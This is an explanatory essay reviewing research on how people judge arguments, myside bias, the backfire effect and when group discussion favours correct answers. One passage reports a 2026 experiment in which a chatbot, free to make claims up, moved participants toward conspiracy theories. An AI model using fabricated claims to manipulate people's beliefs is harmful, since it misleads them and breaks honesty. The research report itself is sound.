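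Authority was much more persuasive at first. The experimenters' word alone persuaded 39 percent of the people who were wrong, the same share that the stranger's proof persuaded in Trouche and colleagues' online experiment.

The experimenters' authority persuaded few people at second hand. None of the people who had taken the experimenters' word said so when they explained their answer. They made up reasons instead, mostly bad ones. Claidière and colleagues showed three of these bad reasons to 35 new people who had started out wrong, and only one ended up with the right answer and a valid reason for it. They also told 28 others that an earlier participant had answered "yes" because the experimenters said it was correct. Four switched to "yes", and only one of the four passed this reason on.

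Claidière and colleagues conclude that prestige affects only people in direct contact with the prestigious person. That seems right for anonymous strangers online, because a reader cannot check whether the experimenters said what a stranger attributes to them. In other settings, authority can also influence people who hear of it secondhand. A child whose father tells her what the doctor said can often ask the doctor, and Claidière and colleagues accept that most people believe scientific theories because they trust teachers and scientists.

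The experimenters also gave everyone the correct answer. An authority who gave the wrong answer just as confidently might have persuaded many people who were right, but this experiment did not test that. The altered problem about two married people does at least show that a proof loses most of its power to persuade when it is no longer sound.

### When experts disagree about the answer

The 1999 study by Stanovich and West covered a wider range of problems, and people mostly moved towards the standard answers. But the researchers wrote the arguments themselves, and some of the problems may not have a correct answer.

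In Newcomb's problem, you may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. People who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1 million, which is an argument for doing the same. But the predictor has already made her decision, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, whatever is in the closed one. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is better.

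In 1974, *Scientific American* printed an argument for each side and invited readers to send in their choice. Of the 652 who replied, 483 said they would take only the closed box. The replies show which argument those readers preferred, but you can't calculate *a* and *b* without first deciding who was right.

Stanovich and West use people's reactions to help decide which answer to a problem is right. They take the idea from a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky and call it the understanding/acceptance principle. If people move towards an answer as they come to understand the problem better, that is evidence for the answer. Slovic and Tversky had applied it to the decision theory rule that you should ignore any outcome that would be the same whichever option you chose. They gave people an argument for the rule and one against it. People found the argument against it at least as convincing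 and didn't tend to change their choices to fit the rule.

In *The understanding/acceptance principle*, Hardman (2001) doubts that the principle can settle which of two theories is right, and says there is little evidence that anyone has applied it successfully. It also can't be used to test whether truth has an advantage, because if the answer people move toward counts as true, truth has an advantage by definition.

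Some of the disputed problems do seem to have a right answer, and the results for these are less encouraging. In one, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is she to have the disease? Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill, so the probability is slightly less than 2 percent. After Stanovich and West explained the standard solution, participants' answers showed no strong tendency to move towards it.

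Trouche and colleagues reply that experts have argued for years about problems of this kind, and that nobody should expect untrained people to discover the underlying theorem. Critics have serious objections to some versions, for example when it is unclear which group of people the statistics should describe. But in this version the person was chosen at random, which makes those objections much weaker. The participants also didn't have to discover the theorem, because the researchers had explained the solution.

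On this problem, participants who correctly put the probability below 10 percent scored lower on tests of cognitive ability than those who put it above 90 percent. Stanovich and West suspect that many of the low answers didn't come from the correct calculation. Someone who reaches the right answer without a good reason can't defend it, so on a problem like this *b* could easily be well above zero.

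## Do people judge others' arguments more fairly than their own?

The argumentative theory predicts that people are lazy about the arguments they produce and demanding about the ones they hear. A direct test is to have someone judge the same argument twice, once as her own and once as a stranger's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, did this by tricking people into thinking their own arguments came from someone else.

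### Your own argument, from a stranger

In an online study, 237 Americans solved five short logic problems, picking one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their earlier answer and an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds.

On one problem, the reminder of the participant's earlier answer was false. People who had answered wrongly read that they had given the right answer, and people who had answered correctly read that they had given the most common wrong one. The answer and explanation presented as another participant's were their own.

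At the end, the researchers described the trick, asked people whether they had noticed it, and analysed the results from those who said no. They then repeated the experiment with 174 new people.

| | Rejected their own argument for a right answer | Rejected their own argument for a wrong answer | Rejected their own argument, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 18 of 44 (41%) | 42 of 64 (66%) | 56% |
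| Second experiment | 16 of 37 (43%) | 34 of 49 (69%) | 58% |

All of these people had thought their explanation good enough to write down a few minutes earlier. The second experiment also showed how little they had checked it while writing, since having to justify a wrong answer hardly helped anyone see that it was wrong. People first gave a quick answer to each problem, then wrote a reason for it and could change the answer. On the problem later used for the trick, 13 percent of those with a right answer changed it, as did 17 percent of those with a wrong one, and the difference was not significant.

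The exclusions are a concern because 53 percent of people in the first experiment and 46 percent in the second said they had noticed the trick. Many of them probably hadn't, since only about a third could say which problem it involved. But people who had answered correctly were more likely to report noticing it (64 percent compared with 41 percent in the first experiment), so excluding everyone who reported it removed many of the better reasoners. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raised the possibility that some of the remaining participants weren't paying much attention, but inattention alone wouldn't make people reject bad arguments more often than good ones.

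A more serious problem is that the trick makes people think both that the argument is a stranger's and that they gave a different answer. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, used the same trick without any arguments. They asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, and later showed them some of their own estimates as another person's advice. In all four experiments, people leaned towards whichever number they believed was their own. So some of the people who rejected their own argument for a logic problem may just have been sticking with the answer they thought was theirs.

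That wouldn't explain why participants rejected bad arguments more often. But all of them saw both a right answer and a wrong one, and some may have recognised the right answer without examining the argument.

A cleaner test would keep people's answers unchanged and show them their own argument as a stranger's argument for the same answer. Trouche and colleagues would expect little scrutiny, because they think people examine an argument carefully mainly when they disagree with its conclusion. On this view, who made the argument matters less than whether the listener agrees with its conclusion. This makes a demanding listener hard to tell from a biased one. Both are tougher on arguments against their own view, though a demanding listener should be toughest on the bad ones.

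### Telling strong arguments from weak ones

In 1979, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had students listen to arguments for requiring everyone to pass an extra exam before graduating. Some students thought their own university might introduce the exam, and others thought a different university might. Strong arguments persuaded students more when their own degree was at stake, and weak arguments persuaded them less. The students with the most reason to resist the exam also paid the most attention to the quality of the arguments.

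However, Petty and Cacioppo chose their strong arguments by testing which ones prompted favourable thoughts in similar students. Their experiment shows that people respond differently to arguments that others find convincing and arguments that others don't. It can't show that the convincing ones are closer to the truth.

Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford avoid this circle by using probability theory as the standard. One example is the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. Textbooks list this as a fallacy, but its strength depends on how hard people have looked. If a single trial has a 10 percent chance of revealing a real side effect, a harmful drug would pass one trial 90 percent of the time, but 50 trials only about once in 200 times. Hahn and Oaksford found that people do judge the argument to be stronger after 50 clean trials than after one. Mercier cites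 similar evidence about appeals to authority, which people discount when the supposed authority isn't an expert or has a conflict of interest.

In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether people prefer the arguments that lead to right answers. Teams of volunteers had written 279 explanations of their answers to problems in logic, probability, reading comprehension and other subjects. The researchers showed these in pairs to 218 people online, who had to pick the better-justified explanation without knowing which answer was right. When one of the two answers was more accurate, people picked its explanation 62 percent of the time. Six experts in logic and reasoning did so 74 percent of the time.

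These figures are better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, but accuracy varied widely between problems. The online raters picked the more accurate side 98 percent of the time on one visual puzzle but only 36 percent of the time on one critical reasoning problem. On a probability problem that only 7 percent of the teams had solved, they picked the more accurate side 52 percent of the time and the experts 44 percent. Neither group had a position to defend, so bias can't explain the low scores, and people can be fair to both sides but still unable to tell which is right.

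### Judging arguments when you already have a side

Much of the evidence for biased evaluation goes back to a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper at Stanford. They chose 24 students who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The studies used different methods, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding, so neither side had the better research overall.

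The students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that favoured deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents rated both negatively, giving the study that favoured deterrence −2.1 and the one that supported their own side −0.3.

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found the same pattern. Supporters rated the study on their own side 3.2 points higher than the opposing study, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points higher.

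Kari Edwards and Edward Smith found in 1996 that people spent longer on arguments against their beliefs, thought of more objections to them and rated them as weaker. In 2006, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported much the same for arguments about gun control and affirmative action, even though they asked participants to put their feelings aside. Their participants who knew the most about politics were among the most biased.

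Intelligence doesn't seem to help much either. Stanovich and West told some American students about a German car that was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles, and asked whether the United States should ban it. About 78 percent said yes. When the car was a Ford and the question was whether Germany should ban it, about 51 percent said yes. Students with high test scores showed as much of this bias as the others. In *The Bias That Divides Us* (2021), Stanovich argues that myside bias, unlike most thinking errors, has little to do with intelligence.

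Recent studies have tried to compare the effect of people's beliefs with the effect of the argument itself. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) asked 112 Americans how far they agreed with eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal. The participants then read a 75-word argument for each claim. Half the arguments were good, and the rest contradicted themselves. For example, one defence of legal abortion included the claim that abortion treats human lives as disposable.

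Participants were told to rate, on a six-point scale, how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones. But people who thought a claim was extremely true rated the arguments for it about 1.2 points higher than people who thought it was extremely false did.

Earlier experiments in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* gave a similar result. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports that in one of these experiments, belief had about three times the effect of quality, and that stating beliefs before or after rating the arguments made no apparent difference. In two experiments with 840 people, described in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) also found that supporters and opponents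 of immigration in Britain each rated their own side's arguments as stronger.

The sizes of the quality and belief effects depend heavily on the materials. If the bad arguments had been gibberish, quality would surely have mattered more than belief. The lack of an interaction between the two in Deans-Browne and colleagues' results is more telling. People distinguished good arguments from inconsistent ones about as well when they agreed with the conclusion as when they disagreed. This is encouraging, because it means their beliefs shifted all the ratings up or down but they still noticed quality. But it doesn't fit selective laziness, which implies that people should be better at telling good arguments from bad when they disagree. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) even reports the opposite in one analysis of similar data, with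 people discriminating better the more strongly they believed the conclusion.

People can also mark an argument down because of who makes it. *The partisan penalty* reports four studies with 4,406 participants, in which people rated the other party's reasons as worse even when the person giving them took the same position on the issue. When the researchers swapped the party labels on the same reasons, the ratings reversed. However, Mercier and Sperber (2019) report an experiment that found no apparent difference in how people evaluated equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources. They expect distrust to reduce only the effort people put into understanding an argument. This could perhaps explain some of the partisan penalty, but people who skim an argument should miss its weaknesses as well as its strengths, so they shouldn't consistently rate it lower.

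### What became of the backfire effect

Lord, Ross and Lepper also claimed that mixed evidence drives people further apart. After reading the same evidence, supporters of the death penalty reported that they had become more favourable to it, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents that they had become less so, by 1.7 points. If so, an argument against someone's view might even strengthen it, which became known as the backfire effect.

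The most famous example came in 2010, when Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had people read mock news articles containing a false claim, some followed by a correction. A correction stating that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction seemed to increase conservatives' belief that it had them. Nyhan and his colleagues later found that correcting myths about vaccines made the people most wary of vaccines less willing to get vaccinated.

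Other researchers mostly failed to find the backfire effect. Guess and Coppock report that Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran 36 versions of the 2010 experiment on a range of issues and found backfire in only one. The Iraq result didn't replicate, although the vaccine result did once.

The Stanford experiment had two weaknesses. It relied on students to report how much their attitudes had changed, and later studies that measured attitudes before and after found no polarization. It also had no comparison group, because every student read both studies. Guess and Coppock found the same self-reported polarization when they copied the original procedure, so they attribute the original result to the lack of a comparison group rather than to chance.

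The researchers randomly assigned people to read different combinations of studies that supported the death penalty's deterrent effect, contradicted it or were inconclusive. The corrected count in their *Errata* is 686 participants. Among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty, people who read two studies in favour of deterrence ended up about one point more inclined to believe in it, on a seven-point scale, than those who read two against. Support for the death penalty itself moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

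They ran similar experiments on the minimum wage and gun control, the latter with a national sample shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Across all three experiments, 23 of their 24 estimates showed attitudes moving in the direction of the information, although only 11 were statistically significant. In the gun control experiment, information against stricter laws reduced support for them by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them. These are average effects, so a few individuals may still have moved in the opposite direction. Coppock (2016) drew on 20 survey experiments in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* and concluded that political information has the effects his title describes.

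Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that backfire effects are rare and can't explain why political misperceptions last so long. He pointed instead to corrections wearing off and to politicians and media continuing to repeat the false claims.

This suggests that arguments can change minds, but we can't learn much from it about whether true conclusions are more persuasive than false ones. The death penalty studies were invented, and people moved towards whichever conclusion they read.

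### When is it reasonable to reject a good argument?

People rate opposing evidence as poor and then move towards the view it supports, which someone who reasons perfectly could also do.

Suppose 80 percent of studies on whether the death penalty deters murder are sound and give the right answer. The other 20 percent are flawed and give either answer at random. A new study finds that it does deter murder. Ann was already 95 percent sure of this, while Bob thought there was only a 5 percent chance.

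In 1,000 cases like this, Bob would expect 800 sound studies, 40 of which would find deterrence, and 200 flawed studies, 100 of which would find it. So he should put the chance that the new study is sound at 40 in 140, or 29 percent. By the same calculation, Ann should put it at 88 percent. They disagree about the quality of a study they have both read, though neither has made a mistake.

Yet Bob should also become more confident that the death penalty deters murder. Of the 140 studies that find deterrence, 45 are right, including all 40 sound ones and five flawed ones that are right by luck. His confidence should therefore rise from 5 percent to 32 percent. He would still think the claim is probably false, so an observer might conclude that he ignored the evidence.

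Biased ratings are therefore weak evidence of biased reasoning. It would be more worrying if Bob came to believe the study's conclusion less after reading it, or if he used his doubts about the study as an excuse not to adjust his view at all.

Bob is right to use his 5 percent in judging a new study if it came from earlier research. If it comes only from his dislike of the death penalty, he is treating a wish as evidence, and Stanovich thinks much of the myside bias in politics is of this kind. Even a strong prior belief is a poor excuse for overlooking that an argument contradicts itself, because a reader can see that without knowing whether the conclusion is true.

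*Reasoning about climate change* found no evidence that only motivated reasoning could explain, and some support for the view that people judge arguments by how well they fit their existing beliefs. In three studies with 3,000 participants, *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* likewise found that prior beliefs affected judgments of climate arguments more than party loyalty or logic did. Surprisingly, adding partisan attacks to the arguments made people rely less on their prior beliefs. A brief warning that an argument might contain a fallacy helped participants tell strong arguments from weak ones, so some of them must already have been able to do this but hadn't made the effort.

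### Objections that nobody answers

Mercier explains studies like those of Edwards and Smith differently. He thinks people first evaluate an argument fairly. If it isn't strong enough to change their minds, they start producing objections to justify rejecting it, in the usual biased and lazy way. In a conversation, the other person could answer these objections, but newspaper readers and participants in experiments get no answer, so their objections accumulate and may leave them more confident in their original view.

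Mercier's evidence is indirect. People judge arguments well in other experiments, and they change their minds more readily in discussion. He notes that written messages in favour of flu vaccination do little to increase support for it, while discussion with experts increases support considerably. But experts in a discussion also supply more information, and people may trust them more in person. Mercier lists as an open question whether people's prior beliefs bias how they evaluate an argument at the moment they hear it.

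Timing could help settle this. If Mercier is right, people who have to rate an argument at once should show little bias, and the bias should grow as they have time to think of objections. If evaluation itself is biased, the bias should appear immediately. *Reasoning about climate change* compared participants who had to answer quickly with others who had time to deliberate. With arguments against the climate consensus, quick judgments did not line up with people's beliefs, and deliberation had an effect, as Mercier would expect. With arguments for the consensus, climate change deniers agreed much less even when they answered quickly, and extra time made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people had heard those arguments before. If so, they may have been remembering old objections, and their quick judgments wouldn't show how they evaluate new arguments.

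Ban, Mahmud and Osman (2026), in *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, tracked the gaze of 57 Chinese students reading passages for and against genetically modified food. The students spent more time on the passage that supported their own view and went back to it more often. This may reflect bias during reading, before anyone has finished composing objections. Reading time alone is weak evidence of bias, though, because Edwards and Smith found that people spent longer on the *opposing* arguments and also took that as a sign of bias. The passage in favour was also always on the left, so if most students shared that view, a habit of looking more at the left side would produce the same result.

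The best test is to answer people's objections to an argument. If they judge fairly and reject the argument only because nobody has answered their objections, good replies should persuade them, even on a subject they care about, whereas biased listeners would dismiss the replies too.

### Arguing with people who believe in conspiracies

Many psychologists have thought that believers in conspiracy theories are hard to persuade because their beliefs meet needs that evidence doesn't address. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 American believers to describe a conspiracy theory in their own words and give their evidence for it. Participants then had a three-round written conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. For one group, the researchers instructed the model to argue against the theory by addressing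 the reasons the person had given. A control group talked to it about something unrelated.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 percent on average and was still that much lower two months later. The effect held even for people who said the theory was important to them. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

People who dismissed every fact they disliked would not have changed their minds like this. The believers' objections could be answered, but most of their friends and relatives wouldn't have known the answers. A believer who mentions the temperature at which steel melts, for instance, needs someone who knows that steel weakens at much lower temperatures.

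The same researchers then tried to find out which part of the conversation persuaded people. In *Just the facts*, they varied the chatbot's instructions. The conversations still worked under most variations, but not when the chatbot had to persuade people without facts and evidence. In another study, led by Esther Boissin, the conversations worked about equally well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. So the effect doesn't seem to depend on politeness or on a belief that computers are impartial.

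These results support Mercier, but they don't isolate the step his explanation depends on, because the chatbot gave people new facts and answered their objections at the same time. To separate the two, researchers would have to give a comparison group the same facts in writing, with no chance to reply. A fall of 20 percent also doesn't show that people weighed the evidence fairly, since someone who gave each fact half the weight it deserved would also have changed their view, but by less than they should have.

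Participants in the 2026 experiment by Costello and colleagues could also get answers to their objections, but the chatbot they talked to moved them about as far towards conspiracy theories as away from them. They had started out unsure, so they were easier to move than committed believers. But the chatbot was free to make things up, and a listener who weighs false claims as fairly as true ones will still reach false conclusions.

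## Which questions let the right answer win?

A listener can check the answer to the bat-and-ball problem on the spot, but not a chatbot's evidence for a conspiracy theory. In 1986, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis tried to spell out this difference. They listed four conditions under which a group member with the right answer can show the others that it is right:

- The members share a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic.
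- They have enough information to find the answer within that system.
- Members who are wrong understand the system well enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it.
- A member who is right has the ability, the motivation and the time to show the others.

The better a group meets these conditions, the more demonstrable the question is for that group. For example, people who never learned algebra can't tell from a short algebra proof that an answer is right.

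A group can also meet the conditions with an unreliable system. Two astrologers who accept the same rules and the same star chart can demonstrate to each other that a couple will be unhappy. Demonstrability favors the right answer only if the shared system leads to the truth, which is a safe assumption for arithmetic but not for every system people agree on.

### A puzzle, a forecast and a moral question

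The table applies the conditions to three questions.

| | How much does the ball cost? | Will inflation be below 2 percent next December? | May a doctor help a dying patient to end his life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared system** | Yes, arithmetic | Mostly, since everyone accepts the official figure | No |
| **Enough information** | Yes, in the problem itself | No, much of it doesn't exist yet | Perhaps about the facts, but they may not settle it |
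| **Others can recognise the answer** | Yes, by adding two prices | Not before December | Only if they share the speaker's principles |
| **Someone can show it** | Yes, in a few seconds | No | Not to people with other principles |

The bat-and-ball problem passes every test, so the right answer should usually win unless the person who solved it keeps quiet. That may happen more often than psychologists assume. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, say that few studies have directly observed what group members do, so it is unclear how often those with the right answer demonstrate it. Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022) have since revised the theory for modern organisations. One of them, Nate Meikle, says in the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022) that someone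 may care more about pleasing the boss than about being right.

The forecast isn't demonstrable because there isn't enough information. If one economist puts the chance of low inflation at 70 percent and another at 40 percent, neither can prove the other wrong today. The result in December won't show who was right either, because both think low inflation is quite possible. You would need to compare dozens of their forecasts with what happened. Parts of the question are demonstrable, though. If the second economist has forgotten that a sales tax will fall in July, the first can show him the law.

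The moral question fails at the start, because people who disagree about assisted dying often disagree about what would settle it.

### How many supporters does the right answer need?

The less demonstrable a question is, the more support the right answer generally needs within the group. Massolo and Traversi describe Laughlin's classification in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*. On highly demonstrable problems, one correct member is enough, so truth wins. On slightly less demonstrable ones, the correct member needs one ally, which Laughlin called "truth-supported wins". On questions of judgment, a group typically adopts an answer only if about two thirds of its members already favour it.

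An ally helps on a question such as what the capital of Australia is. Someone who knows it is Canberra can't prove it to people who think it is Sydney, unless someone has an atlas. But if a second person also remembers Canberra, the others have a reason to believe them, because two people are unlikely to make up the same small city.

In *The more the merrier*, the crucial test of demonstrability is whether people who failed to solve a problem can recognise a correct solution. If they can't, a group may reject a correct solution that one of its members has found, even on a logic problem.

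### When groups do worse at logic

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and deciding whether the conclusion follows takes only logic and the information on the page. Massolo and colleagues gave eight syllogisms to 239 Argentinian students, about half working alone and half in groups of three to five that had to agree on each answer. The students had to decide whether each conclusion followed logically, and the instructions included examples of valid and invalid arguments.

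Groups judged 81 percent of the valid syllogisms correctly, compared with 68 percent for individuals. But on the two invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions, groups averaged 0.99 out of 2, while individuals averaged 1.22.

One of these has the premises that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow. If every writer were a famous woman who didn't act, and some other famous women did act, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false.

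Psychologists call the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable "belief bias". It shows up clearly when the scores are converted into the share of syllogisms that people accepted as valid:

| Syllogism | Accepted by individuals | Accepted by groups |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 84% | 95% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 39% | 51% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 53% | 69% |
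| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 12% | 9% |

Discussion helped people tell valid arguments from invalid ones only when the conclusion was unbelievable. Groups then accepted valid syllogisms about 60 percentage points more often than invalid ones, compared with about 40 points for individuals. When the conclusion was believable, groups accepted both kinds more often than individuals did, but were no better at telling them apart.

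It is less certain that discussion did harm. Each group gave only one answer, but the researchers analysed the 120 students who worked in groups as if each had answered separately. This makes the difference between 0.99 and 1.22 look more reliable than it is. In a second experiment, 115 students answered alone and then in groups. On the same two syllogisms, they got 51 percent right alone and 44 percent in groups, a difference that was not significant.

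Even a lack of improvement is surprising, because individuals in the first experiment got these syllogisms right 61 percent of the time. Some of them must have guessed, since there were only two possible answers. But if only 22 percent understood the problem and everyone else tossed a coin, individuals would still be right 61 percent of the time, and about 63 percent of groups of four would include someone who understood. If that person always persuaded the others, and the remaining groups tossed a coin, groups would be right about 81 percent of the time, whereas the actual groups were right about half the time.

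### Why nobody objects

You can show that a conclusion follows by going through the premises. To show that it doesn't, you have to describe a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and somebody first has to think to look for one.

Massolo and colleagues explain their result with the selective processing model. In this model, people who find a conclusion unbelievable look for a situation that refutes it. If the argument is valid, they can't find one, and may reluctantly accept the conclusion. People who find a conclusion believable look for a situation that fits it. With the writers and actresses they find one immediately, because the premises and the conclusion are all true in the real world, and they take this as a sign that the argument is valid. In a group, everyone finds the same conclusion believable, so everyone looks for support and somebody is sure to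 find it. Applying the model to groups is a hypothesis, since psychologists developed it for people reasoning alone, but it agrees with Mercier's prediction that people who share a view accumulate reasons for it with little scrutiny.

The students could have refuted the argument without much ingenuity. In another of the syllogisms, no lion is a domestic animal and some felines are domestic animals, so some lions are not felines. This has the same form as the argument about writers, and students rejected about nine in ten syllogisms of this kind. Anyone who compared the two could have shown the group that the form is invalid, but people have little reason to look for such a comparison when nobody doubts the argument.

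Massolo and Traversi also checked what each member had answered alone in the second experiment. The 24 groups gave 192 answers, and none was right unless at least one member had already answered that question correctly. Similarly, Claidière's discussion group that started with no correct answers ended with none. Truth wins fitted 79 percent of the group answers and majority rule fitted 69 percent, so they concluded that truth wins described these groups best.

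That conclusion overstates how readily the right answer wins. When most members are right, both rules predict that the group will be right, so those cases can't distinguish between them. Cases in which only one member was right are more revealing, and in those the group adopted the right answer just 27 percent of the time. A rule requiring two correct members had a fit of 77 percent, almost as good as that of "truth wins".

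In another experiment, Massolo and Traversi gave 111 students syllogisms whose conclusions were for or against abortion, which Argentina had legalised in 2020. This time, majority rule fitted 48 percent of the correct group answers and "truth wins" fitted only 21 percent. Massolo and Traversi suggest that students may have tried to persuade the others of their stance on abortion instead of the right answer, but call this highly speculative.

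Different counting methods may explain much of the contrast between the experiments. In the abortion experiment, all but five of the 153 correct group answers came from groups with at least one member who had been right. Counted by the method used for the factual syllogisms, nearly all of them would have fitted "truth wins". A student who was the only one in the group to be right also prevailed more often in the abortion experiment, in 7 of 17 cases.

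Students in the abortion experiment were better at rejecting invalid arguments for conclusions they believed when they worked in groups, improving from 62 percent alone to 75 percent. Massolo and Traversi think this is because members disagreed about abortion, so some of them looked for refutations. That would match the explanation for the writers and actresses, but 92 percent of the students were in favour of abortion, and 17 of the 25 groups had no opponents. Students also got worse in groups at rejecting invalid arguments for conclusions they *didn't* believe, falling from 77 to 65 percent, which the explanation doesn't predict.

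If a group can't recognise the right answer, it may count votes instead, which works badly on problems like these. Vercammen, Marcoci and Burgman (2021), in *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets*, gave 95 online workers four syllogisms on which logic and believability conflict. The workers got an average of 1.45 right. The researchers then formed groups of randomly chosen workers, who never spoke to each other, and took the most popular answer in each group. The results got worse as the groups got larger. When the researchers used only the 35 workers who had done reasonably well on a test of cognitive reflection, larger groups did better, because the right answer was now the popular one.

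### Climate, diagnosis and forecasts

Some questions about the real world have answers that are nearly as demonstrable as a puzzle's. The climate stabilisation task asks what must happen to emissions for the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to stop rising. They must fall until no more carbon dioxide enters the air than leaves it, but people often think they only need to stop rising. The mistake is easy to see once someone compares the air to a bath, whose water level keeps going up as long as more flows in than drains out. In *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, 75 percent of groups chose the right answer, compared with 65 percent of pairs and 38 percent of individuals. There were only about 20 of each, and only the difference between groups and individuals was significant. When the researchers questioned the members of the pairs separately afterwards, 53 percent gave the right answer, the same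 share as before they had talked, so some had evidently agreed to an answer without being convinced.

Other questions have a right answer that nobody in the discussion can prove. *Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026) cites studies in which discussion improved medical diagnosis, lie detection, and forecasts of economic and political events. These gains may show that truth has an advantage well beyond logic, but they could also arise without anyone judging an argument, since pooling several people's answers often improves on the average person's. It therefore matters whether researchers compare the groups with average individuals or with pooled individual answers.

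In the diagnosis study, advanced medical students examined simulated emergency patients, either alone or in pairs. Hautz, Hautz and Kämmer (2020), in *Whether two heads are better than one is the wrong question*, report that pairs were right 68 percent of the time and individuals 50 percent. The researchers also paired individuals at random, without letting them talk, and took the more confident person's diagnosis. These artificial pairs were right only 57 percent of the time, so talking improved accuracy beyond what came from choosing the more confident person.

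If pairs had always adopted a correct diagnosis when either student would have found it alone, and all the cases were equally hard, they would have been right 75 percent of the time. They came fairly close. Diagnosis meets Laughlin and Ellis's conditions reasonably well, because the students have learned the same medicine, and one who hasn't thought of a blood clot in the lung may see at once that it explains the symptoms. But pairs may also have done better because they chose better tests, though they ordered no more of them than individuals did. Hautz and colleagues warn that such comparisons can't show why a group did better.

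The cause is even harder to identify in forecasting. Carbone and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Barbara Mellers and others of a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast political events. Volunteers who worked in teams were more accurate than those who worked alone. But team members could share news as well as arguments, and a forecaster who learns from a teammate that an election has been postponed can improve her forecast without any skill at judging arguments.

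### Lies and false news

Discussion helps only a little when people try to detect lies on video, where viewers have very little they can use to prove that someone is lying. According to Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village*, Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley found that groups of three correctly told lies from truths 61.7 percent of the time in their first experiment, compared with 53.6 percent for individuals. Combining the judgments of three people who hadn't talked gave 54 percent, so the improvement seems to have come from discussion. Nearly all of it was in recognising lies rather than true statements.

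Other researchers have had less success. In *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues cite two studies in which neither pairs nor groups of three to six did better than individuals, though the study of larger groups used only two speakers. In their own experiment, 250 people judged whether written accounts of holidays were true. Most then read other people's judgments and reasons, while the rest reread a short summary of the account. Accuracy rose from 64.6 to 66.6 percent overall. Reading one other person's reasons helped slightly more than rereading, but the difference fell just short of significance. Reading 13 people's reasons didn't help significantly more than reading one person's.

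Carbone and colleagues had 111 Italian students rate two true and two false news stories on a six-point scale. The students then discussed some of the stories for six minutes in groups of three, wrote down their own arguments about the others, and rated them all again. Accuracy on the false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion, but only from 3.88 to 4.08 after writing alone, which was not a significant change.

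Accuracy on the true stories, however, fell slightly, from 3.30 to 3.15. Carbone and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a weak argument can make people doubt a story, while only factual evidence can establish that it is true. But students would also have got better at the false stories and worse at the true ones if they had simply become more suspicious of everything. The improvement in accuracy across all four stories was not significant.

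The students' responses to each other can be read the same way. Among those whose partners had initially been more accurate about a false story, 30 of 45 improved, while only 16 of the 44 with less accurate partners got worse. But there was also a general drift towards disbelief, since 15 of the 22 students with equally accurate partners improved and only one got worse. The difference between the first two groups could therefore reflect a truth advantage or this general drift. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check whether students also resist less accurate partners when the story is true.

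One result contrasts with the one for the writers and actresses. In four groups, all three students first believed a false story, but 5 of these 12 students rejected it after the discussion. The instructions asked them to discuss what suggested that the story was fake as well as what suggested that it was true. Unlike the students with the syllogisms, they may therefore have had a reason to look for objections even though they all agreed.

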